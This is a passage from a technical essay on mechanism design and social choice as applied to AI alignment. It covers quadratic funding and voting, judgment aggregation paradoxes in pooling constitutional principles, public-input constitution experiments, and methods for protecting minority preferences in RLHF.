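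This is what simple adjustment leads to in Mark Walker's paired-difference mechanism, where a person's price depends only on the others' messages. In the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, a larger $\gamma$, and so a larger charge for departing from the others' average, makes people more cautious about correcting the total on their own. In the earlier example with Dana, Eli and Faye, the value of another hour falls by \$1 with each hour. If all three choose their best reply to the previous round, the error in the total changes each round by a factor of

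$$\frac{2\gamma-6}{2\gamma+3}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Factor per round | What an error of 10 hours becomes after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.5 | −33.8 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 8.7 |

With a charge of 0.3, the group never reaches the equilibrium, but with a charge of 5 it is close to it after three rounds. A very large charge also slows the group down in this example, because each person mostly copies the others.

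Chen and Plott (1996) noted that the mechanism had until then existed only in theory, and tested it with different values of $\gamma$. Chen and Tang (1998) compared values of 1 and 100, and tested Walker's mechanism too. The high value did far better than the low one, which did better than Walker's mechanism. According to *Supermodular mechanism design* (2010), both experiments found much better convergence where $\gamma$ was high enough to make the mechanism supermodular. In a supermodular mechanism, a person's best reply rises or stays the same when the others raise their messages, so people no longer overcorrect. In the example, this requires $\gamma$ to be at least 3. The threshold is higher in larger groups and where the value of an extra unit falls faster.

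Healy (2006) compared five mechanisms over repeated rounds and found that a simple model in which people respond to others' recent choices predicted behaviour well. His results and Chen and Tang's show that people may never reach the efficient equilibria of some mechanisms. A designer therefore has to show both that an efficient equilibrium exists and that ordinary trial and error leads to it. The second requirement rules out Walker's mechanism but leaves Groves and Ledyard's with a well-chosen $\gamma$.

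Even then, the group has to face the same decision repeatedly. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, says the Groves–Ledyard mechanism needs several hundred repetitions, and doubts that a mechanism needing even 100 has any practical use. The number must depend on $\gamma$, but a town deciding whether to build a bridge decides only once. It is also hard to set $\gamma$ correctly without already knowing how quickly people's values fall.

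### Quadratic funding

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has used the pivot or Groves–Ledyard mechanism to pay for public goods. Saijo recalls the economist Leif Johansen's 1977 objection that communities almost never provide public goods by asking people to reveal their preferences. Quadratic funding has come closer to regular use. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018 to top up donations to projects that benefit many people.

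If person $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2,$$

and a sponsor pays the difference between $F$ and the donations. Suppose four people give \$1, \$4, \$9 and \$16 to a free software library. The square roots add up to 10, so the library receives \$100, of which the donors provide \$30 and the sponsor \$70. If one person had given the entire \$30, there would have been no match. If 30 people had given \$1 each, the library would have received \$900.

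The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. A donor who gives another dollar raises the project's funding by

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}.$$

In the example, another dollar from the person who gave \$16 raises total funding by about \$2.50, so that person should stop giving when an extra dollar of funding is worth 40 cents to them. By the same reasoning, it is worth 30, 20 and 10 cents to the other three. The four values add up to \$1, the cost of an extra dollar of funding. This is Samuelson's condition, and it holds for any number of donors because the fractions $\sqrt{c_i}/\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}$ always sum to 1.

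This derivation requires several premises:

- The sponsor can pay every match in full, and donors ignore whatever they will have to contribute to the sponsor's budget.
- Each donor is a separate person who acts alone and cares only about their own benefit and expense.
- Donors correctly anticipate one another's donations, since the result is a Nash equilibrium.
- Each extra dollar of funding is worth less than the one before, and the money people will give is an acceptable measure of their benefit.

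Having to anticipate others' donations also caused trouble in the Groves–Ledyard experiments. The last premise also gives richer people more influence, though less than in proportion to their donations, because the formula uses square roots.

### Gitcoin's rounds

Since 2019, the platform Gitcoin has run quadratic funding rounds for open-source software, much of it connected with the Ethereum blockchain. Its experience shows how each of these premises can fail in practice.

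Sponsors commit a fixed sum to a round before anyone donates. If the matches set by the formula total more than that sum, Gitcoin scales them down. Suppose it can pay only a tenth of each match. The software library's match falls from \$70 to \$7, and another dollar from its largest donor now raises its total funding by \$1.15 instead of \$2.50. That donor has much less reason to give, so the efficiency result no longer applies. Projects also compete with each other, because a larger match for one leaves less for the others.

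Fake accounts are a more obvious problem. If someone splits a donation $c$ equally among $k$ accounts, the project receives $kc$, provided the sponsor pays in full. The owner of a worthless project could donate \$30 through 30 accounts, and the project would receive \$900. Gitcoin found groups of fake accounts in its rounds and responded by checking identities. Its Passport system, introduced in 2022, scores accounts by evidence that a real, distinct person controls them, such as established accounts on other services.

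Identity checks do not stop collusion, because a project owner can persuade 30 real people to give \$1 each and repay them afterwards. In a milder version, donors hope that the project will later reward its early supporters with free tokens. They may care very little about the project, but the formula counts their dollars as evidence of a public benefit.

Gitcoin's later rules therefore look at who gives together. The match is a sum over pairs of donors:

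$$F - \sum_i c_i = \sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{c_i c_j}.$$

Buterin proposed reducing the contribution of any pair who support many of the same projects, so that no pair can draw more than a fixed amount from the pool. Gitcoin adopted a version of this and has more recently used a rule that discounts agreement within clusters of similar donors. The limit per pair reduces how much a given number of accounts can take. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so identity checks are still necessary.

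These corrections also have drawbacks. Thirty programmers who rely on the same three libraries may donate in the same pattern without ever having spoken to each other, and the rule treats them the same as a group that colludes. The match no longer follows the original formula, so the formula's proof of efficiency no longer applies.

The rounds show that quadratic funding can attract many small donors. They don't show whether the money went where it was worth most, because how much the donors valued each project is unknown. In an experiment, the researcher would have assigned those values.

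### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting uses a similar formula for collective choices. Casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$, so the first vote costs 1 and the tenth costs 19. If each extra vote raises the chance of getting one's way by $\varepsilon$, and the result is worth $u$, a voter gains most by casting $v=\varepsilon u/2$ votes, which maximises $\varepsilon u v - v^2$. People who perceive the same $\varepsilon$ therefore cast votes in proportion to how much they care.

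In practice, organisers usually give everyone an equal budget of credits that have no other use. This removes the advantage of wealth, but votes no longer reflect how strongly one person cares compared with another. Suppose a voter with 100 credits cares about two issues in the ratio 4 to 3. The best ballot is 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, since $8^2+6^2=100$. Someone who cares a hundred times as much about both issues would cast the same ballot. Voters also have a reason to misreport their preferences if they think one result is already decided. If the first voter believes that a vote on the more important issue is only half as likely to matter, the best ballot becomes about 5.5 votes on that issue and 8.3 on the other.

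In 2019, the Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank 107 bills that needed funding. Each member had 100 credits. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The vote separated the favourites from the rest, which a simple list of the bills each member supported might not have done. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a competition for public-service projects, gave each voter 99 credits. Casting ten votes for one project took 100 credits, so nobody could spend all 99 on a single project, and someone who cast nine votes for a favourite still had 18 credits for others.

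Neither example tests whether the votes were honest or the priorities right. Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned survey respondents to quadratic voting or an ordinary rating scale. They found initial evidence that quadratic voting gave a clearer measure of what the most strongly motivated people wanted. That is useful for a survey, but it doesn't show that respondents told the truth.

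### Which problems would affect AI raters?

None of these experiments asked people to judge AI responses, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference. Developers also have little field experience with these schemes. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, find that mainstream AI has yet to adopt ideas from the cryptocurrency world, such as decentralised governance, in any real way.

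The problem most likely to carry over is that raters lose nothing by misreporting. Soyama and Mori's subjects saw their earnings after every round, yet many never settled on truthful reports in the yes-or-no version. Individual raters would rarely change the model and might wait months to see the new version, so they could hardly learn from experience that honest reports benefit them. It might help to ask raters for their ideal level of some trait, such as how cautious medical advice should be, and to charge for misreports as Cason and colleagues did. But in a large group, any charge based on one person's effect on the average would be tiny.

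Misunderstanding would probably carry over too, since most contractors would find a pivot charge at least as confusing as economics students do. Clear advice takes little effort and is worth giving. Whether raters should believe it depends on whether the developer uses their reports as promised, and raters usually cannot check this.

Bad equilibria seem a minor concern, as only one of 180 pairs ended up in one, even when they could see a payoff table. Failure to converge would rule out the Groves–Ledyard mechanism for most AI decisions. A developer who revises a constitution once a year cannot ask the same people to adjust their messages over dozens of rounds, although an online panel could do so for a single setting, such as typical reply length.

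The risk of fake accounts and collusion depends on who may take part. A company that hires its raters knows roughly how many people are rating, but the operator of a public website where anyone can vote on a model's behaviour can't be sure how many people are behind the accounts. Any rule that rewards broad support, as quadratic funding does, makes extra accounts more valuable. A developer would have to verify voters' identities, and organised groups of real people could still collude.

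The laboratory results may also be too optimistic for AI. Many misreports can leave the decision on a yes-or-no project unchanged, because it depends only on whether the total is above the threshold. A reward model has to learn how much better one response is than another, so exaggerated reports could distort it even where they don't change which response is preferred. The experimenters also gave their subjects definite values to report, whereas raters may have no settled preference.

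## Pooling principles into a constitution

The payment schemes in those experiments settled one decision at a time. A constitution contains many principles, and several may apply to the same request, so a group that votes on each question separately can contradict itself.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Faye are deciding how their chatbot should treat a request. All three agree that it should refuse if and only if the answer could cause serious harm and the information is also hard to find elsewhere.

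| Person | Could the answer cause serious harm? | Is it hard to find elsewhere? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
| Eli | yes | no | no |
| Faye | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority still rejects refusal. Large groups have the same problem. If 60% of a population accept each condition, and accepting one makes people neither more nor less likely to accept the other, only 36% accept both.

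### List and Pettit's theorem

Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a majority that the defendant's conduct breached such a contract, while only a minority finds both and holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns rules that turn each person's judgements on a set of statements into the group's judgements, under three conditions:

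- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people exchange their sets of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

Rational judgements are complete (for every statement, they accept either it or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The theorem states that if at least two people judge two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim, no rule can meet the three conditions and always give the group rational judgements.

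In the table, two people accept that the answer could cause harm, two that the information is hard to find, and two that the chatbot should not refuse. By anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat these three statements alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts the shared rule. If it rejects all three, it accepts refusal while denying both conditions for it, which also contradicts the rule. For larger odd groups, we can add pairs of people, one who answers yes to all three questions (harm, hard to find, refuse) and one who answers no. Each pair adds one supporter to each statement, so support stays equal. In an even group, opinion on refusal can split equally, so the group must either accept both refusal and its negation or reject both.

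Like Arrow's theorem, this result depends on judging each item separately. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is a demanding condition, and most of the practical remedies drop it.

### Ways to restore consistency

Dana, Eli and Faye could vote only on the two conditions and use their shared rule to decide whether the chatbot refuses. It would then refuse, although two of them think it should answer. They could instead vote only on whether it should refuse. The chatbot would then answer, but the group would have no agreed reason for answering and so nothing to guide it on the next request.

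Voting on each condition separately can even override a unanimous verdict. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees agree that they should give up a pay rise for a safety measure only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each condition passes by two votes to one, which commits the group to giving it up.

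The group could also take the questions in a fixed order and vote on each one only if the earlier answers leave it open. If harm comes first, then availability, then refusal, the chatbot refuses. If harm still comes first but refusal comes second and availability last, the group decides that the answer could cause harm and that the chatbot should give it. This commits the group to the view that the information is easy to find, which two of its three members reject. Whoever sets the order can therefore determine the outcome, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which statements should come first.

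Raising the threshold also works, but it leaves some questions open. With three questions, the group would accept a statement only if more than two thirds of its members did. Fewer than a third would then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member would accept all of them. Because that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. In the example, no statement has more than two thirds support, so the group decides nothing. With $k$ questions, a statement needs more than $(k-1)/k$ support, which is 95% for 20 questions.

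In some groups, majority voting never causes a contradiction. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. The people can be lined up so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything. Dana, Eli and Faye cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone on one of the questions and all three would need to stand at one of the line's two ends.

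The contradiction also requires logically connected statements. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, work out which sets of statements allow separate votes under a range of further requirements. A group can accept both "be honest" and "be kind", so votes on general principles like these do not clash. But the two principles become connected when an honest answer to a particular user would be unkind. A developer who collects votes only on general principles therefore postpones the conflict until someone applies them.

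### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, had members of the public propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data.

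Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and suggestions they considered irrelevant, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

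To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated chance that a member agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and ranks higher, although its overall support is lower (86% against 89%). The measure protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in the first group and 80% in the second scores 0.72, while one with 80% and 92% scores 0.74. If the software split the first group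 into two identical halves, the scores would become 0.65 and 0.59, reversing their order.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. They acknowledge that no threshold was the true one, but chose this one because it made the two constitutions comparable and training more likely to succeed.

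Huang and colleagues then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for comparing two responses. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording matters because someone who agrees that a chatbot should be respectful may only want it to meet a reasonable standard, not to be as respectful as it can. Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight through repetition, but they also gave no extra weight to principles with more support. They didn't ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles and left that to the model.

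### What the public constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

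The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU and 85.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the other model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

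People who talked to both models found little difference between them, and no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points to the public model's 0, a lead that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text calls this score harmlessness but its table calls it harmfulness, so it is unclear which model did better.

The reduction in bias is the most striking result, but it comes from a single training run per constitution, so some of it may be chance. The team also removed repetitions from the public's constitution but not from Anthropic's, so the two differed in more than who wrote them. None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, which *C3AI* (2025) describes as a question nobody had yet investigated.

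Huang and colleagues also report that participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the percentages who agreed and disagreed were 75 points apart. This is encouraging, but general statements are easy to agree with, and people may endorse them without a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that "AI should be honest" may attract different support from "AI should not deceive users". If so, changing the wording could change the constitution. The argument rests on older research into political opinion, and a developer could test it by showing each version to a random half of a sample.

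### Starting from responses

In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked people to judge specific responses instead of principles. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for judging the responses.

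The company then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from support for the Model Spec.

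To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI tried an automated method and one led by a researcher. In the automated method, a reasoning model suggested a change, and the ranking model tested whether the change increased agreement with participants. The researcher read the participants' explanations and noticed a concern that the automated method had missed, about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others. Proposals that affected the highest-priority rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI did not check the final wording with the participants, and it acknowledges that they had judged each case without weighing one principle against another.

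Public input therefore has an advisory role in the Model Spec, and OpenAI decides what to adopt. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described updates based on outside feedback and pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its more recent *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback as one influence on revisions, alongside experience from deployment and new capabilities. Anthropic also decided what to adopt from its 2023 vote, which it ran as an experiment separate from the constitution behind its products. It later used a principle on disability rights from the vote for Claude 3, released in 2024. Turning votes on one-line statements into a reasoned text like Anthropic's 2026 constitution would take a lot more drafting.

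### Choosing principles as a set

Choosing a fixed number of principles from a longer list resembles electing a committee, which social choice theorists call multi-winner voting. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as one of several models for collective decisions in AI development.

Suppose 100 people must choose five principles. Sixty approve only of principles that favour frank answers, and 40 approve only of principles that favour caution. If the five principles with the most approvals win, all five favour frankness. Under proportional approval voting, a person's first approved principle in the constitution counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and the set with the highest total wins. That set has three frank principles and two cautious ones. Its total is 170, compared with 165 for four frank principles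 and one cautious one, and 137 for five frank principles. Under group-aware consensus, every principle scores zero because one of the two groups doesn't support it at all.

Proportionality makes sense for a parliament because its members can bargain, which principles cannot do. If the developer drew one principle at random for each comparison, as Bai and colleagues did, the feedback model would apply a frank principle 60% of the time and a cautious one 40%. Each side would have its share of the training data, but the constitution would contain no rule for which side should win when a user asks a difficult question. Consensus scoring avoids this by leaving out the disputed principles, so the constitution may give no guidance on the questions that divide people most.

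People may also judge a set of principles differently from the individual principles in it. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each that a language model had extracted from human data. The first used only preferences between responses. The second, made with a method they call Grounded Constitutional AI, used raters' written reasons for their preferences and general statements from PRISM participants about how AI should behave.

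Reasons help because a preference can have several explanations. One rater preferred the longer of two replies to a user's nonsense words, explaining that the shorter one sounded snarky. Without that explanation, a developer might infer that the rater liked detail. The general statements add concerns that rarely come up in ordinary use. Fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but in only 0.7% of the reasons for preferring particular responses. OpenAI's method can also miss such concerns, since participants could react only to the prompts OpenAI had selected.

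Of 51 people who saw both complete constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both without seeing the full lists, and they did not favour the grounded ones. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, the grounded principles averaged 4.44 and the others 4.57. Bell and colleagues report a significant difference on one of seven further qualities, although their intervals suggest differences on two, fairness and resistance to distortion. The principles from the other constitution scored higher on both.

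Bell and colleagues explain this by arguing that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. Someone who reads the whole list can notice what is missing, and participants often chose the grounded constitution because it dealt with false or harmful information. But the two surveys also asked different kinds of question. Almost every principle scored above 4 for personal agreement, which left little room for scores to differ, whereas people comparing two constitutions had to look for differences. The result is still a good reason not to rely on people's approval of each principle separately. Bell and colleagues regard their constitutions only as candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify as a whole.

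### Who settles conflicts between principles

Even a ratified list of principles does not determine how to combine them. Suppose three principles bear on the job-offer question. Directness and usefulness favour the firm answer, while respect for the user's autonomy favours the balanced one. The firm answer wins if each principle has one vote, but the balanced one wins if autonomy takes priority.

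Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the way principles are applied affects the result. They had language models infer principles from three sets of human preferences, then used the principles to predict further choices. In one method, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In another, the model applied each principle separately, and a majority vote across principles determined the response. With the same principles, the two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%.

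The choice of model mattered too. When two different models both judged a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. These were short, machine-inferred principles, and a careful text that explains its priorities should leave less room for interpretation. But replacing the feedback model can still change what a constitution requires, even if its wording stays the same.

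In List and Pettit's terms, a developer who leaves conflicts to the feedback model restores consistency by appointing an authority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who also have to weigh competing principles when rules and earlier cases do not settle a dispute. But judges give reasons that later courts can follow or criticise, while the feedback model in Bai and colleagues' method produces only a probability for each response. One remedy, which Huang and colleagues also suggest exploring, is to have the public judge particular cases. A developer could publish these verdicts with the principles, as precedents for the model to follow. The verdicts might contradict the principles, as in the example with Dana, Eli and Faye, but the contradiction would be visible before training.

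### Asking only what to block

A group may agree on what a chatbot must not do even if it cannot agree on what the chatbot should do. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this narrower question, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each voter evaluates all the options and states which ones are acceptable. A voting rule then returns every option that has society's consent, which may be all of them or none. Unlike in a committee election, the number of options selected is not fixed in advance, and someone else chooses among the permitted options later.

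One proposal gives three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For the first reason, the natural rule is a fixed threshold, such as acceptance by 60% of voters. Threshold rules are provably the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat voters equally, treat options with identical evaluations equally, and never block an option because one more voter accepts it.

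A threshold does not distinguish scattered mild objections from the strong shared objection of a minority. For that purpose they define the Disapproval Veto Core. A group $S$ among $n$ voters can block option $c$ if nobody in $S$ accepts $c$ and

$$\frac{\text{number of options that everyone in } S \text{ prefers to } c}{\text{number of options}} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

In the original job-offer example, 45 of 100 raters rank the firm answer A below both B and C. They prefer two thirds of the options to A, which is more than $1-0.45=0.55$, so they can block A if they all find it unacceptable. If they all find A acceptable, they cannot block it, even though they prefer B and C. Asking raters which answers are acceptable therefore gives the rule information that pairwise comparisons lack.

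This veto is sensitive to near-copies because it depends on the proportion of options that the group prefers to A. Suppose the developer adds a second version of A that everyone likes exactly as much as the first. The 45 now prefer only half the options to A, so they can no longer block it, and doing so would take at least 51 people. As with Borda scores, a developer would have to merge such copies first.

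Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues recommend a variant meant to combine majority support with minority protection. A minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters accept that option, and a further step removes options when clearly better ones are available. They tested several rules on five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgements about AI. They found that rules that could violate one of the three principles in theory also did so on real data.

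Collective consent would suit the part of a constitution that sets limits, and would leave the developer free to choose a style within them. It works less well where blocking one option forces the model to take another. Suppose 40% of people find it unacceptable for a chatbot to answer a certain medical question and another 40% find it unacceptable to refuse. If consent requires 70% of people to accept an option, neither option has it, but the chatbot still has to do one or the other.

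## Alternatives to a single pooled objective

A chatbot with a single policy on a disputed medical question will fail many people, whether it answers or refuses. The developer could instead give different users different answers, or train on several rewards at once. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how badly a single reward serves people who disagree with the majority.

### What a single reward costs a minority

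Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that chooses response A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that chooses A 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons learns the pooled rate of 74%, which is 16 percentage points below the majority's rate and 64 above the minority's.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that each group $u$ has its own Bradley-Terry reward, a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta_u$. Let $s_u$ be the group's share of the raters and $\theta^*$ the weights that reproduce the pooled shares. With two groups, let $\epsilon$ be the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. Then

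$$\|\theta^* - \theta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_u)}{4D},$$

where $D$ is the greatest length a response's list of features can have. The numerator is the distance between the group's choice probability and the pooled one. Dividing by $4D$ converts it into a distance between weights, because a small change in the weights can change the probabilities only slightly. With more than two groups, $\epsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than any third group is.

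They then bound the alignment gap, which is how much better group $u$ would do, by its own reward and after the drift penalty, with a policy trained for it alone:

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty, $\lambda$ is large when the responses vary in every feature, and $L$ is large when the policy gives some responses very little probability. This bound is stronger than the proof supports. The proof needs the square of the first inequality but leaves $\epsilon(1-s_u)$ unsquared, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. It also drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The formula is therefore a better guide to what makes the gap grow than to its size.

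This result, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, shows only that one policy cannot be ideal for groups that want different things. A group's size also matters less than their discussion suggests, because $1-s_u$ only doubles as the group shrinks from half the population to almost none of it.

Their experiments show the drawback of a single reward model more directly. GPT-4 played two groups of raters. One group preferred answers a child could understand, and the other preferred answers only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the mix of raters and measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group.

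| Ratio of first group to second | Accuracy for the first group | Accuracy for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10 to 1, the model predicted the smaller group's choices worse than chance. But the first row shows that a single reward could serve both groups fairly well. Weighting the two groups equally in training would have restored most of the accuracy for the minority and lowered accuracy for the majority by about 5 points.

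### Preference collapse

A minority can also lose out when the reward model has recorded its preferences correctly, because a light penalty for drifting from the original model magnifies small differences in score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A policy that simply maximises reward gives the first response every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for cases where the policy all but ignores a minority's preferences.

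A heavier penalty, however, makes the trained model inherit the starting model's biases, which is their main concern. If the starting model gives one of the two responses 90% of the time and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the trained model also gives that response about 90% of the time, whether 51% or 49% of raters prefer it. When 51% prefer that response, no value of $\beta$ can bring its share down to 51%, because training can only make the higher-scoring response more likely.

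Xiao and colleagues report that this happens in practice. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from a small language model, one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, and so falls quickly as the text gets longer. If that is right, the finding is weak evidence about minority opinions, because a model can assign each long answer a tiny probability and still produce long answers half the time.

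Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a reward for variety:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)}.$$

With two possible responses, the policy then gives each one as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts raters would choose it. When any text is allowed, the policy also gives some probability to gibberish, and one of Xiao and colleagues' two models stopped producing fluent English. They therefore apply the variety term only to responses that the starting model finds reasonably likely. By their own measure, this version brought the policies 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's probabilities than standard training did. But near-copies of an answer still increase how often the policy gives it. If two answers score equally and one has ten wordings, the policy gives that answer 91% of the time.

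### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to protect minorities by training the policy for whichever group currently gets the least from it:

$$\max_\pi\; \Big[\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. The method starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models and repeats. It sorted the simulated raters correctly by the fourth round, but these raters were GPT-4 following two opposite instructions, and real people are much harder to sort.

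GPT-4 compared each resulting chatbot with the model it was trained from. By the standards of the group that liked difficult answers, the chatbot trained with the new method won 60% of comparisons. Chatbots trained on a single reward won 45% when that group was outnumbered ten to one, and 52% when the groups were equal in size. The test used only 50 prompts, so the difference between 60% and 52% could easily be chance.

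The method protects groups regardless of their size. Suppose 99 raters assign a reward of 1 to the firm answer to the job-offer question and 0 to the balanced one, while one rater does the reverse. Without a drift penalty, the policy gives each answer half the time, so one person has as much influence as the other 99. If that person valued the balanced answer at 2, the policy would give it only a third of the time, because everyone would then have the same expected reward. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of anyone's rewards, which is why Shirali and colleagues rejected this objective in favour of the average.

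The developer also chooses the number of groups. If the population contains three groups and the developer fits two reward models, raters in the third group are assigned to whichever model fits them less badly, and the policy never accounts for them as a separate group.

### A guarantee for each group

Groups compete in this way only if everyone gets the same policy. A chatbot with user accounts can often use information about each user, such as their settings and earlier conversations, to tailor its responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask whether this tailoring lets a chatbot serve many groups well at once.

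For groups that do not overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately in each. But one person may be young, a parent and an expert, and can still receive only one answer. Treating every combination as a separate group would turn ten groups into as many as 1,024, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with a procedure for a single prompt and a fixed list of responses:

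1. For each group, keep a lottery over the responses and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, combine the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, with more influence for groups with larger weights.
3. Ask the user to compare two responses, and use the answer to estimate how each of those groups' lotteries would have done against the combined one.
4. Raise the weights of the lotteries that would have won and lower those of the others, and move each lottery towards the response the user chose.
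5. After the last user, deploy the average of the combined policies from all the rounds.

The combined lottery can neither beat nor lose to itself, so the gains and losses in step 4 cancel out. If one group's lottery kept beating the combination, its weight would keep growing, which is impossible when the total hardly changes. In the end, no fixed lottery can beat the deployed policy by much in any group.

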